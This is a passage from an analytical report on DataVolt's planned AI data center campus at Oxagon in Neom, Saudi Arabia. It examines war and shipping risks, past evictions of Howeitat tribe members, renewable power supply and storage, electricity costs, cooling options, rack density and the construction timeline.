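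The main argument for a state cluster is that the ministry or the utility would have reasons to fix problems with its networks even if the data center failed, because those networks already serve other customers. At Oxagon, Neom provides the land, the local power network and the water, so a single budget cut could delay all three. Oxagon looks like a reasonable choice for a single 100 MW building. A developer planning 1.5 GW would normally want to avoid relying so heavily on one landlord, and DataVolt can still reduce that reliance by building later phases elsewhere.

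### The war and Oxagon's position

The war has made Oxagon more valuable as a port because ships can reach it without entering the Persian Gulf, but it has also increased the risk to expensive equipment there. In April, an industry commentator quoted by The National (2026) described Neom as a "practical node" in Saudi Arabia's Red Sea trade. The port's traffic was still small. It had handled about 2% of Saudi imports the year before, according to All Israel News' *Saudi Arabia stops work on NEOM’s The Line* (2026).

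Oxagon is still exposed to the war despite avoiding Hormuz, because of Houthi attacks along the Red Sea. The Houthis' main territory in Yemen is at the opposite end of the sea, more than 1,500 kilometers from Oxagon, but in 2023 and 2024 they fired missiles and drones at the Israeli port of Eilat, which is even farther from their territory. Oxagon is also much farther from Iran than the data centers on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast. The distance gives air defenses more time to react, but the campus is still within range.

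The Red Sea coast has also become a more tempting target as oil exports have moved there. Shipments from Yanbu, a port south of Oxagon, quadrupled between February and April to more than 29 million barrels a week, according to Financial Times figures cited by All Israel News. An attacker would probably choose Yanbu over a half-built data center, but a strike on an off-site substation or desalination plant could still shut the campus down.

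For construction, shipping is the more immediate problem. Cargo from Europe can reach Oxagon through the Suez Canal without passing Yemen. Cargo from Asia, such as any cooling equipment DataVolt buys from LG in South Korea, must either pass Yemen or go around Africa and through the canal, which adds weeks. AI chips are light and valuable enough to fly, but transformers and chillers mostly aren't, and one late shipment of either could make a 13-month schedule impossible to meet.

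Data Center Map's *DataVolt NEOM DC* shows only a rough location for the site because the directory has restricted public access to addresses in parts of the Middle East during the conflict, which it calls "the current geopolitical situation".

Insurance is a likely way for the war to raise costs even if nobody attacks Oxagon. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners buy that cover separately, and lenders often insist on it. Insurers can raise its price or withdraw it at short notice when fighting spreads. DataVolt's lenders will want to know who pays if cover becomes unaffordable during construction, or if an attack leaves the campus intact but knocks out Neom's power network.

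### Evictions from Neom's land

Many of the people who lived on land that Neom took over were members of the Howeitat tribe. In April 2020 Saudi security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had posted videos of himself refusing to leave his home in the village of al-Khuraybah. The authorities said he had fired at officers who came to arrest him. In October 2022 a court that handles terrorism cases sentenced three other members of the tribe to death, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in January 2023. UN human rights experts objected in May 2023, saying the authorities had reportedly arrested the men for resisting eviction.

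Rabih Alenezi, a former Saudi intelligence officer, told the BBC in 2024 that his orders for clearing al-Khuraybah allowed killing people who resisted. The BBC could not independently verify this. The government says more than 6,000 people moved to make way for Neom, but the human rights group ALQST puts the number higher. Saudi officials describe the moves as relocation with compensation and the prosecutions as terrorism cases.

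The best-known evictions took place farther up the coast from Oxagon, near the planned seaward end of The Line, where the villages of Al-Khuraybah, Sharma and Gayal were demolished. Oxagon grew up around an older port near the town of Duba. People may still have lost land there, and the sites are not entirely separate, since MEED Projects lists a pipeline from Neom's industrial city to Gayal.

DataVolt had no part in these events, most of which happened before Vision Invest founded it. They could still affect the campus, because many international banks have committed to checking how a large project's land was acquired and how the people on it were treated. A bank that applies this commitment strictly may ask about the power lines and pipes that serve the campus as well as the plot DataVolt leases.

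## Running the campus on sun and wind

Oxagon's substations have spare capacity, but Neom still needs enough power to supply them. Solar and wind farms could generate as much electricity over a year as the campus uses, at a reasonable cost. Supplying renewable power in every hour, including on still nights, would cost much more, and Neom does not appear to have built the plants or batteries for it. When the first 100 MW opens, it will probably run on electricity made largely from oil and gas.

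### How much electricity the campus needs

At constant full load, 100 MW of computers would use 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) a year. The 360 MW first phase would use 3.15 TWh and the full 1.5 GW campus 13.1 TWh, almost five times what all Saudi data centers used in 2024. The country used 333 TWh that year, including about 2.8 TWh in data centers, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) in *AI and Energy*, a study from the Riyadh energy think tank KAPSARC.

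These totals leave out cooling and electrical losses, which makes them too low, but they are also based on computers always running at full load, which makes them too high. Alshehri and colleagues assume that an AI data center averages 80% of its full load, and they put the average PUE of existing Saudi data centers at 1.5. With both adjustments, the campus would use 20% more electricity than the totals above. At a PUE of 1.3 it would use only 4% more, so the totals are good enough for a first estimate.

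The required size of a solar or wind farm depends on its capacity factor, which is its yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Reasonable assumptions are 30% for sun-tracking panels at a sunny desert site and 40% for turbines at a windy site. Neither figure was measured at Neom, whose large plants are only now coming into service.

| Computing load | Use in a year | Solar alone | Wind alone | Half the energy from each |
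|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.88 TWh | 333 MW | 250 MW | 167 MW solar, 125 MW wind |
| 360 MW | 3.15 TWh | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW | 600 MW solar, 450 MW wind |
| 1.5 GW | 13.1 TWh | 5 GW | 3.75 GW | 2.5 GW solar, 1.9 GW wind |

Neom's green hydrogen plant provides a rough check on the assumed capacity factors of 30% for solar and 40% for wind. Its owners plan to make about 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, which takes about 210,000 tonnes of hydrogen. Splitting a tonne of hydrogen from water takes 50 to 55 megawatt-hours, so the plant would use around 12 TWh a year, including the ammonia works. To supply that, its roughly 3.9 GW of solar and wind capacity would need an average capacity factor of about 35%. The assumed factors give 34% for the same mix of solar and wind.

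The full campus would need slightly more renewable electricity than one of the largest green hydrogen projects in the world. On solar alone, it would need 5 GW of capacity, while all of Saudi Arabia had about 6.6 GW of renewable capacity in 2024, according to Mukaddam and colleagues.

### Getting through the night

A 333 MW solar farm would produce as much electricity in a year as 100 MW of computers use, but only in daylight. On the longest winter nights at Oxagon, the sun is down for almost 14 hours. If there is no wind on such a night, 100 MW of computers would need 100 MW × 14 hours = 1.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) from storage. The first phase would need 5 GWh and the whole campus 21 GWh.

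That last figure is 44% of the 48 GWh of batteries that Saudi Arabia aims to install nationally, according to Alshehri and colleagues. In 2024 Neom was seeking a supplier for a storage pilot of just 21 MWh at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Enowa expects Duba energy park bids* (2024). The pilot would run 100 MW of computers for less than 13 minutes.

If batteries cost $150 per kilowatt-hour installed, 1.4 GWh would cost $210 million and 21 GWh about $3.2 billion. DataVolt would have to buy somewhat more than this to cover cooling, charging losses and the capacity that batteries lose with age. It would also need extra solar panels, because a solar farm sized on its average yearly output produces too little power in December and during dust storms.

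Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, has announced a project that gives a better idea of the full cost. It plans to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, for about $6 billion. In proportion, 100 MW at Oxagon would need about 520 MW of panels, 1.9 GWh of batteries and $600 million, and 1.5 GW would need $9 billion. (Masdar's 5.2 GW is the rating of the panels themselves. After conversion for the grid it would be nearer 4 GW, which is the kind of capacity used in the table above.)

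Wind reduces the storage the campus needs, but by less than its average output suggests. With the mixed supply in the table, 100 MW of computers would have 125 MW of wind turbines. On an average night the turbines would produce 50 MW, so the batteries would have to supply the other 50 MW for 14 hours, or 0.7 GWh, half of what they would supply without wind. On a still night the turbines would produce only 12.5 MW, 10% of their capacity, and the batteries would have to supply 1.2 GWh. A campus that had to get through the worst night without backup power would therefore need almost as many batteries as one without wind.

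A grid connection helps much more, since other power plants can cover windless nights. DataVolt could then size its batteries for ordinary nights or do without batteries. But at night, Saudi Arabia's grid power comes mostly from plants that burn gas and oil.

DataVolt could also ask its tenants to use less power when the wind drops. According to *Saudi Arabia's data centre expansion*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, data centers elsewhere have mostly done this with work that can wait, such as batch processing and some AI training. Saudi Arabia would also need rules on paying operators to cut their use. But chips lose value within a few years, so a company that has bought them will usually want to run them all night, even on expensive electricity.

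### What "100% renewable" and "net zero" can mean

Annual matching lets a company call its supply 100% renewable if the renewable electricity it buys or produces over a year equals what it uses. Hourly matching requires the two to be equal in every hour. With a 333 MW solar farm, a grid connection and no batteries, the first 100 MW would score 100% on the annual test. On a day when the sun is up for 10 of the 24 hours, it could score no more than 42% on the hourly test.

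Companies can also pass the annual test by buying certificates, each recording that a renewable plant somewhere produced one megawatt-hour. The first 100 MW would need 876,000 certificates a year. At an illustrative $2 each, they would cost less than $2 million, a small addition to the power bill. If the certificates come from solar farms that the state was going to build anyway, buying them does little to reduce emissions.

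"Net zero" is even looser, because carbon credits could offset whatever the campus emits. The wording in NEOM (2025), "designed to operate at net zero", also seems to cover only emissions from running the campus, not those from making the concrete, steel and chips.

Alshehri and colleagues use a rate of 0.568 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for the fossil-fueled Saudi grid. At that rate, a constant load of 100 MW would cause about 0.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, and the full 1.5 GW campus would cause 7.5 million, or about 1.3% of national emissions. If Saudi Arabia reached its target of 50% renewable power by 2030, the rate would fall to 0.21 and the full campus would cause 2.8 million tonnes a year.

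They attribute a 68% cut in data center emissions to that cleaner mix, which slightly overstates its effect. The change from 0.568 to 0.21 is a cut of 63%, and the rest comes from the more efficient buildings they assume in the same scenario.

A facility could "integrate" renewable sources, as NEOM put it in August 2026, without passing either test of 100% renewable power.

### What Neom could supply in late 2026

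The main objection to the renewable plan is that the data center would start on power from oil and gas plants, because Neom would at first rely on the national grid. MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, raised this objection in the month of the signing. Neom intends to run entirely on renewables one day.

DataVolt does not appear to have answered this directly. Nanda came closest in his interview with Mukaddam and colleagues, where he described a "dedicated renewable energy supply from the grid", with green hydrogen as a second source. MEED Projects also lists a "dedicated NEOM renewable energy grid" as the campus's main supply. Neither names a power plant or gives a date. Electricity from different plants mixes on a shared grid, so unless Neom builds separate lines, "dedicated" can only describe a contract or an accounting method.

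Neom now has very large solar and wind farms, but they belong to NEOM Green Hydrogen Company (NGHC), a joint venture of Neom, ACWA Power and the American company Air Products, which built them to supply its own hydrogen plant at Oxagon. They have 2.2 GW of solar, 1.67 GW of wind and a 600 megawatt-hour battery, according to MEED Projects' *NGHC*, which puts the contract for them and their power lines at about $2.8 billion. In March 2026, NGHC said this work was about 95% complete (Bush, 2026). The plant was ready for testing by mid-August and should start commercial operation in 2027, according to MEED's *Construction completed on $8.5bn Neom hydrogen project* (2026).

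The campus would need a much steadier power supply than the hydrogen factory. NGHC has over 2 GW of electrolyzers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and its battery could run them for only about 18 minutes. That is enough because the factory can make less hydrogen when the sun sets or the wind drops. A data center with paying tenants has far less freedom to cut its power use. Copying NGHC's mix of solar, wind and batteries would therefore not be enough for the campus, even though the two would use similar amounts of electricity over a year.

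However, NGHC may temporarily have electricity to spare for DataVolt. Air Products expects "a long commissioning process" at the hydrogen plant, decarbonfuse reported, which could leave a surplus in 2027 and 2028, when the data center's first 100 MW is due to open. That first phase would need only about 7% of what the solar and wind farms can produce.

The plant has a "dedicated transmission grid", according to Zawya's *NEOM green hydrogen plant reaches major milestone*, so using that surplus might require connecting the grid to Oxagon's network. The banks providing NGHC's $6.5 billion loan would probably also want a say in who gets the power. The surplus would shrink as hydrogen production rose, so it could not support the later phases.

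The plants Neom planned for its other users are much less advanced. In 2024 Enowa was evaluating bids for a 1.2 GW wind farm at Gayal and an 800 MW solar farm at Shiqri, according to MEED's *Neom renewables IPP advisory work continues*. At the capacity factors assumed above, the two would produce 6.3 TWh a year, twice what the first phase needs and about half what the full campus does. Enowa does not appear to have announced a contract for either.

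A larger renewable program has been delayed repeatedly. Neom once planned 55 GW of renewable capacity and expected to approach developers about the first 3 GW by early 2024, according to MEED's *Neom to award Gayal wind farm in Q2*. The date for inviting bids then moved to the end of 2024 and later to the third quarter of 2025, according to MEED Projects' *ENOWA*. The cuts to The Line have removed much of the demand that the 55 GW was meant to serve, but the campus may now be one of the best reasons left to build the first 3 GW.

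In 2024 Neom was also seeking builders for two gas-fired power plants at Duba, near Oxagon, with capacities of 300 MW and 500 MW. MEED reported that they would run continuously until 2030, although Neom hoped to convert them to hydrogen or another renewable fuel by 2027 or 2028. The first was supposed to be finished in 2024, but bids were not due until August of that year. If Enowa has since built the plants, they are the most obvious local source of power for the campus at night.

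### The power line from Yanbu

The largest addition to Oxagon's supply will probably be a transmission line from the south. Hitachi Energy (2023) announced agreements to supply three high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links for Enowa, with a total capacity of up to 9 GW. The first, a 3 GW link, would connect Oxagon with the Yanbu area, more than 650 kilometers away. Direct current loses less energy over that distance than the alternating current that ordinary grids use, but it needs a large converter station at each end.

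MEES reported that the first link was due in 2027. Hyundai E&C has a contract for 207 kilometers of the line, including 450 towers, and was due to finish by July 2027, according to Power Technology. Engineers would then have to test the whole link. By early December 2026, neither Enowa nor its contractors appeared to have announced that the link was complete, so it seems more likely to start operating in late 2027 or in 2028 than in early 2027.

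On capacity alone, the link would solve most of the problem. The first 100 MW of the campus would use about 3% of the link's capacity, and the full campus would use half. Modern Power Systems (2026) described a "bipole" design, in which the two halves of the link can normally work separately. If one half failed, the other could still carry about 1.5 GW, but the campus would have to share that power with the rest of Neom.

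The link would do less to support the renewable claim. Yanbu is a center of conventional power generation, and a line from there will carry whatever the national grid is producing. It can also carry power the other way, so Neom could sell surplus solar power at midday and buy electricity back at night. Under annual matching, the midday sales could offset the night purchases, but under hourly matching they would not count toward the night's use.

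### What each source of power would cost

In the United States or Europe, DataVolt or its tenants could sign a long-term contract directly with a new solar farm. Middle Eastern rules generally do not allow such contracts, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). Data center operators in the region either run power plants they own for their own use or buy from the state-backed supplier. DataVolt will therefore probably have to build its own plants or rely on Enowa and the national grid.

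Saudi solar power is very cheap while the sun shines. The Al-Shuaiba project set a record low of $10.40 per megawatt-hour, according to Alshehri and colleagues. DataVolt presumably means this kind of price when it advertises cheap renewable energy. Power at all hours costs several times as much. If Masdar's $6 billion is spread over 25 years at 7% interest, its round-the-clock supply costs about $59 per megawatt-hour before maintenance.

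The table compares the options for supplying a constant load of 100 MW. The grid prices are the published Saudi tariffs for cloud computing and industry. The other costs are rough estimates.

| Supply | Cost per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide a year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solar farm and batteries | About $60 | Almost none in operation | About $600 million of extra capital |
| Neom's network | No published price | Depends on which plants feed it | Neom has not built most of its planned renewable plants |
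| National grid | $48 to $53 | 0.5 million tonnes, or 0.18 million if the 2030 target is met | Certificates would change the claim but not the power |
| Solar by day, grid for 14 hours | About $32 at the record solar price | 0.3 million tonnes | Fails the hourly test every night |
| Gas turbines on site | $35 to $55, with gas at $2 to $4 per million British thermal units | 0.3 to 0.5 million tonnes | Needs a steady fuel supply |
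| Turbines burning green hydrogen | About $240 for fuel, at $3 per kilogram | Almost none in operation | Wastes about three-quarters of the original electricity |

The cheapest option on this list is solar by day and the grid by night, and DataVolt may well end up with something like it. That would be a real improvement on buying everything from the grid. With enough extra solar, DataVolt could also pass the annual test and call the campus 100% renewable, even though fossil-fueled plants would supply more than half of its electricity on winter days.

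An on-site simple-cycle gas turbine with an efficiency of 38% emits about 0.53 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, nearly as much as the current grid. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, emits much less but takes longer to build.

Hydrogen makes little sense as an everyday fuel. It takes about 52 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a kilogram, and burning that kilogram in a turbine returns about 13, or a quarter. A battery returns 85% or more of the electricity used to charge it. But an operator can store hydrogen for weeks, so it is better suited to rare emergencies.

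The Red Sea, a Saudi resort area farther down the coast, already runs without the national grid. ACWA Power brought its utilities into full commercial operation on renewable energy alone in September 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Acwa reaches commercial operation for renewable-powered Red Sea utilities* (2026). Huawei, which supplied the batteries, gives their storage capacity as 1.3 GWh, close to the 1.4 GWh that the first 100 MW at Oxagon would need for a long, still night. The DataVolt leaders who came from ACWA probably know people who have built such a system.

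But they may not be able to buy the same equipment. Nanda told Martin that DataVolt's infrastructure would use no Chinese components or technology. China makes most of the world's solar panels and battery cells, and Chinese companies supplied the wind turbines and solar modules for the hydrogen plant. If the pledge covers batteries on the campus, DataVolt will probably pay more for them. If Enowa owns the solar farms and batteries, DataVolt could argue that they are outside its supply chain.

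### Whether 48 hours of backup is realistic

A data center needs backup power even with a reliable supply, because a fault on a power line can stop thousands of chips mid-job. MEED Projects lists large batteries at Oxagon, along with gas turbines that can burn green hydrogen, for up to about 48 hours of independent operation. It does not specify how much of the campus they would support.

Batteries alone could not plausibly power the whole campus for 48 hours. Running 100 MW for that long takes 4.8 GWh, and running 1.5 GW takes 72 GWh, one and a half times the national storage target. The batteries would more likely supply power for minutes or a few hours while the turbines started.

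The figure is feasible with hydrogen for the first building but very ambitious for the rest. At 38% efficiency, turbines would burn about 380 tonnes of hydrogen to run 100 MW for 48 hours. The hydrogen plant should make about 580 tonnes a day at full production, so it could replace that amount in less than a day. The full campus would need about 5,700 tonnes, or 10 days of the plant's output. Hydrogen is bulky and hard to store in such amounts, and NGHC plans to turn its hydrogen into ammonia for export.

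Storing enough ordinary liquid fuel for 48 hours is easy. The first 100 MW would need about 1.3 million liters, which fits in a medium-sized industrial tank, and many data centers keep a day or two of diesel on site. The 48-hour figure is therefore credible if the turbines run on fossil fuel, at least at first. This would add little to emissions if they ran only a few days a year.

The 48 hours of backup power is also poorly suited to covering still nights. If DataVolt ran the hydrogen turbines every time the wind dropped, they would become part of the normal supply, and the company would need enough hydrogen for dozens of nights a year.

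### Saudi power prices and the 15-year offer

The Saudi cabinet approved a special electricity price for cloud computing companies in 2021. At 18 halalas, or $0.048, per kilowatt-hour, it was among the lowest in the world, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021). The industrial price is 20 halalas, or about $0.053. Alshehri and colleagues use both prices but note that the government had not yet decided exactly what data centers would pay. A constant load of 100 MW, before cooling, would cost about $42 million a year at 18 halalas and about $47 million at 20 halalas.

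DataVolt may not qualify for the lower price. Applicants must have a cloud computing registration or license, and electricity must make up more than 20% of their operating costs, according to *Request Electrical Tariff*, a page from CST, the Saudi communications regulator. DataVolt leases out buildings, so it may not count as a cloud company.

A tenant such as Nebius is clearly a cloud company but could fail the 20% test. Based on national cost figures, the chips for 100 MW might cost about $3.3 billion, or $660 million a year if they last five years. If the regulator counts that depreciation as an operating cost, electricity would be well under 10% of operating costs.

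In a newer government offer to AI data centers, MCIT promises "globally competitive" power prices locked in for 15 years, but it has not published a price. It is unclear whether the offer applies at Oxagon, where Enowa runs the local network. A fixed price would reassure lenders, since Saudi Arabia has raised its regulated energy prices before and may do so again to reduce its deficit. It would also weaken the case for building solar farms and batteries, because protection from price rises is one of the main reasons for a company to own its power supply.

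Cheap electricity probably matters less to customers than Neom suggests in its marketing. In Alshehri and colleagues' model, doubling the price from $48 to $96 per megawatt-hour raises the cost of computing by at least 10% in a fairly inefficient building. Low use raises it far more, from about $0.50 per unit of computing in a busy data center to more than $3.40 at an average load of 10%. The model uses capital costs of $10,000 per kilowatt, roughly what DataVolt expects to pay for the building alone. With chips included, electricity would be an even smaller share of the total cost. Most tenants would therefore do better to pay a little more for reliable power than to accept frequent interruptions for a discount.

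### Evidence that would show a real renewable supply

A signed supply contract naming the solar and wind farms would be the best early evidence that the campus will run on renewable power. The farms should be new, with a combined capacity of around 1 GW for the first phase, and their output should not already be promised to the hydrogen factory. A contract that promised "renewable energy from the grid" without naming any farms would be very weak evidence, since DataVolt could meet it with renewable energy certificates.

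The size of DataVolt's battery orders would help show which test it intends to pass. For a 100 MW load, buying 1 GWh or more would suggest a serious attempt to use solar power through the night. A system of 50 or 100 MWh would provide about an hour of backup at most, leaving the campus dependent on wind, turbines or the grid after dark.

Once the campus opens, DataVolt could publish its hourly electricity use alongside the output of the plants that supply it, as well as how long its turbines run and on what fuel. Customers with climate targets may ask for these records, and some large technology companies already try to match their use with clean power hour by hour. If DataVolt publishes only a yearly percentage, that will usually mean the hourly figure is much lower.

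## Cooling, design and construction of the first 100 megawatts

For every 100 MW of computing at Oxagon, DataVolt has to remove about 100 MW of heat, day and night, on a hot and humid coast. It has not disclosed how. Work began in August 2026, but DataVolt has not named a main contractor. Its 13-month schedule depends on equipment that often takes a year or more to arrive.

### How heat gets from a chip to the outdoors

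The densest AI servers use liquid cooling because air carries too little heat. If the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes through, a 50-kilowatt rack needs about 4 cubic meters of air or 1.2 liters of water each second. Fans can barely move that much air through one rack, and they can't move enough for a rack that uses three or four times as much power.

In a liquid-cooled rack, each chip has a cold plate on top, a metal block with narrow channels that coolant flows through. The warm coolant then goes to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the building. The coolant and water don't mix, which keeps dirt out of the narrow channels.

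LG Electronics (2026), which may supply DataVolt's cooling equipment, announced in July that Nvidia had certified its 600-kilowatt coolant distribution unit. Removing 100 megawatts of heat would take about 167 of these units, not counting spares.

Cold plates often cover only the processors, leaving fans to cool the memory, power supplies and network equipment. Many buildings therefore need both liquid and air cooling. LG Electronics sells combined systems, which it describes in *공기냉각부터 액체냉각까지 AI 데이터센터 열관리 솔루션 사업 본격 확대* (2025).

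Each heat exchanger works only if one side is cooler than the other, so every stage uses up a few degrees. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin generation could run on water at 45°C. If the distribution unit uses up 4 degrees and the outdoor cooler another 7, outside air alone can cool the water until the air reaches about 34°C. Summer afternoons at Oxagon are often at least that hot, so the building would need chillers (large refrigeration machines) for part of the summer but rarely in winter. Servers that need water at 20°C would require chillers almost all year.

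### Outside air, evaporation or seawater

The simplest way to release the heat is with a dry cooler, in which fans blow outside air over pipes, as in a car radiator. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which removes much more heat for the same fan power. Towers work best in dry air. On a humid coast, they might cool water only to about 32°C in summer, though that is cool enough for many cold plates. The third option is to pump seawater through a heat exchanger and return it to the sea a few degrees warmer.

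The table gives rough estimates for 100 MW of heat.

| | Outside air | Evaporation | Seawater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 5 MW for fans and pumps; up to 25 MW on hot afternoons if chillers do all the work | About 4 MW, or 15 MW with chillers | About 4 MW, or 15 MW with chillers |
| Water | Almost none after the first filling | About 4,700 cubic meters of fresh water a day | About 300,000 cubic meters of seawater a day, nearly all returned |
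| Corrosion | Salt and dust attack outdoor coils | Salts build up in the towers and leave scale | Severe; usually needs titanium or similar metals |
| Effect on the sea | None directly | Brine from making the fresh water | Warm discharge, chlorine, and larvae killed at the intake |

Evaporative cooling could use less power than air-cooled chillers even if its water has to be desalinated. Producing 4,700 cubic meters of fresh water a day takes about 16 megawatt-hours, an average load of 0.7 MW, which is much less than the cooling towers could save. Getting the water to the site is the main difficulty, since Neom does not appear to have announced that Oxagon's water transmission line or main reservoir is finished. The full campus would need about 70,000 cubic meters a day, the output of a fairly large desalination plant.

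Seawater cooling uses little electricity, but it requires an intake, an outfall and environmental studies, all of which take time. The northern Red Sea has some of the world's most heat-tolerant coral reefs, which Neom has promised to protect. Lenders commonly ask that a discharge warm the sea by no more than 3°C at the edge of the area where it mixes with the surrounding water. The first 100 MW could probably meet that limit. The full campus would return about 52 cubic meters of warm water every second, and a badly placed outfall could do serious damage.

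For the first 100 MW, outside air with chillers for the hottest hours looks like the best choice. DataVolt would not have to wait for Neom's water network or get a permit for a sea outfall. Salt is manageable if DataVolt pays for coated coils and regular washing. LG strengthened the salt resistance of air conditioners it supplied to a seaside warehouse in Singapore, according to LG Electronics' *현지 특화된 고효율 HVAC 솔루션, 싱가포르 초대형 물류센터에 ‘낙점’* (2025). Those units are much smaller than data center chillers, but their coils are also exposed to salt.

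### What DataVolt has disclosed about cooling

Neom and DataVolt have never publicly chosen among the three. MEED reported "advanced cooling technologies" in February 2025, and Neom wrote of "innovative cooling technologies" in August 2026. MEED Projects lists "advanced liquid cooling", which is slightly more specific but describes only how heat leaves the racks.

The best clue to the cooling design is the memorandum that DataVolt signed with LG in Riyadh on 2 September 2025. LG would supply cooling for DataVolt's data centers, including the one at Oxagon, according to *LG Taps Middle East Growth With NEOM Oxagon AI Data Center Partnership* (LG Electronics, 2025). LG described a business that combines large chillers with coolant distribution units. This suggests that the building will have liquid cooling and at least some refrigeration, but it doesn't show whether the chillers will release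 their heat to air, a cooling tower or seawater.

The third party to the memorandum was Shaker Group, LG's Saudi distributor. Shaker's chairman and chief executive are both named Abunayyan, as is one of the two families behind DataVolt's parent. If they are related to that family, as seems likely, LG may have a better chance of winning the order than most companies that sign such a memorandum.

The order does not seem to have been secure in the weeks after the signing. LG asked the Saudi government to support its supply of cooling to Oxagon, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Discusses Cooling Solution Collaboration for Neom City with Saudi Government*. In *LG전자, AI 데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 공급계약 7%대↑*, 윤 (2026) reported that LG had signed cooling contracts in the Middle East by October 2026, but did not name the customers. DataVolt could be one of them, but neither company appears to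 have confirmed it.

LG later agreed, on 5 October, to supply air-cooled chillers for more than 5 GW of North American data centers, according to *LG Electronics secures North American AI data center cooling deal* (Ko, 2026). That is over 50 times the capacity under construction at Oxagon. The deal adds to LG's workload, and a memorandum would not normally reserve DataVolt a place in LG's production schedule.

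### Rack density and the next generation of chips

MEED Projects lists a density of 50 kilowatts per rack for the campus, so 100 MW of IT load would fill 2,000 racks. That density is low for a building that opens in late 2027 or 2028.

| Type of rack | Power per rack | Racks for 100 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Figure listed for Oxagon | 50 kW | 2,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin | About 130 kW | About 770 |
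| Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 200 kW | About 500 |
| Densest design Nvidia has announced | About 600 kW | About 170 |

The 50-kilowatt figure may be an average across racks. One 130-kilowatt computing rack for every two 10-kilowatt racks of storage and network equipment would average 50 kilowatts per rack. The figure may also be an early planning estimate, since MEED Projects last updated its entry in January 2026, before Humain joined the building project or Nebius considered renting space there.

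Nebius's choice of hardware is a good guide to what tenants might install. Verdict reported that the company plans to start delivering Vera Rubin capacity to Meta in early 2027. By the time Oxagon opens, Nebius will probably want that generation or a newer one.

A building designed for 50-kilowatt racks can still hold denser ones, but fewer of them. If each row had space for 20 racks and cables that could carry 1 megawatt, the cables could supply only five 200-kilowatt racks, leaving three-quarters of the row empty. DataVolt would lose little rent because tenants usually pay for power, and bare floor is a small part of the cost.

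Cooling is harder to change. A 600-kilowatt distribution unit could serve 12 of the planned racks but only three 200-kilowatt racks, so the pipes would have to deliver four times as much water to each rack position. If DataVolt had designed the hall mainly for air cooling, it would need to add pipes and pumps, perhaps while other tenants' computers were running nearby. The floor could also be too weak, since a full Blackwell rack already weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Nvidia's planned move to 800-volt direct current for its densest racks would also require different electrical equipment.

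Redesigning during construction can delay a project by many months. Meta paused work on several data centers in late 2022 to redesign them for AI. DataVolt could reduce this risk by oversizing the main pipes and leaving the final connections in each hall until a tenant has chosen its chips. Both the builders and the lenders would then urgently need a binding lease, but Nebius had signed only a preliminary agreement by October 2026.

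Another option is to build separate halls for ordinary equipment and dense racks. Humain and Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom company STC, are developing a 50 MW data center in Riyadh. It will have one 5 MW hall for ordinary equipment and four 11.2 MW halls for dense racks, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026).

### The order of construction

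Data center owners usually hire one contractor for both design and construction, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The owner can then hold that contractor responsible if, for example, the cooling does not work with the electrical system.

The contractor first levels the ground, digs trenches for cables and pipes, and pours foundations. It then puts up the frame, roof and walls while other crews prepare bases for the outdoor equipment. Electrical and cooling work takes longer and usually costs more than the structure. Before any tenant moves in, engineers run the halls with electric heaters in place of computers and cut the power to check that the building keeps working.

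To finish by early October 2027, DataVolt would need to start those final tests around July. Installing the equipment could easily take three or four months, so most of it would have to reach Oxagon by about April 2027. The table counts back from that month, using rough ranges for the waits on new orders from Western suppliers in 2026. A buyer that had reserved factory capacity could wait much less.

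| Equipment | Typical wait | Latest order date for delivery by April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers for a grid connection | 2 to 3 years | April 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smaller transformers beside the halls | 9 to 15 months | January to July 2026 |
| Switchgear, which controls and isolates circuits | 10 to 18 months | October 2025 to June 2026 |
| Large diesel generators | 1 to 2 years | April 2025 to April 2026 |
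| Chillers | 6 to 12 months | April to October 2026 |

DataVolt may avoid the longest wait, which is for large transformers, because Enowa's new substations at Oxagon already contain them. If the substations can supply the building at a suitable voltage, DataVolt will need only smaller transformers. Nanda's schedule would be much harder to believe at a site without that equipment.

Generators could be the hardest item to get on time, if DataVolt uses the usual diesel sets for backup. In June 2026 the Indian developer HyperNext ordered 96 generators to provide 192 MW, or 2 MW each, according to Indian Chemical News' *HyperNext awards 192 MW data center power contract to Kirloskar Oil Engines* (2026). DataVolt would need 65 of that size to back up 100 MW of computing and 30 MW of cooling and losses. Indian suppliers may deliver faster than Western ones. Chinese suppliers might too, but DataVolt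 has banned Chinese components.

The table also shows that DataVolt should already have ordered most of this equipment by September 2026, when the loans were still unfinished, though Nanda described them as close to completion. Vision Invest could have paid the deposits from its own funds, as developers sometimes do to save time. If it did not, DataVolt probably can no longer meet the October 2027 date.

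Factory assembly can recover some time. In September 2026 LG introduced cooling modules with the pumps, valves, tanks and pipes already fitted inside a container-sized frame, as 류 (2026) reported in *LG전자, '블록형 냉각설비' 모듈러 솔루션 공개…AI 데이터센터 구축기간 줄인다*. Crews have less pipework to do on site, and the owner can add cooling as more servers arrive. The modules would suit Oxagon, where nearly all skilled workers have to come from elsewhere, but they would not shorten the wait for a transformer.

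### Who is building it

DataVolt had not publicly named a main contractor by early December 2026. In January, the MEED Projects database listed two Indian companies, Sterling & Wilson and Larsen & Toubro, among the bidders. The entry has not been updated since, so its award date of June 2026 was a forecast.

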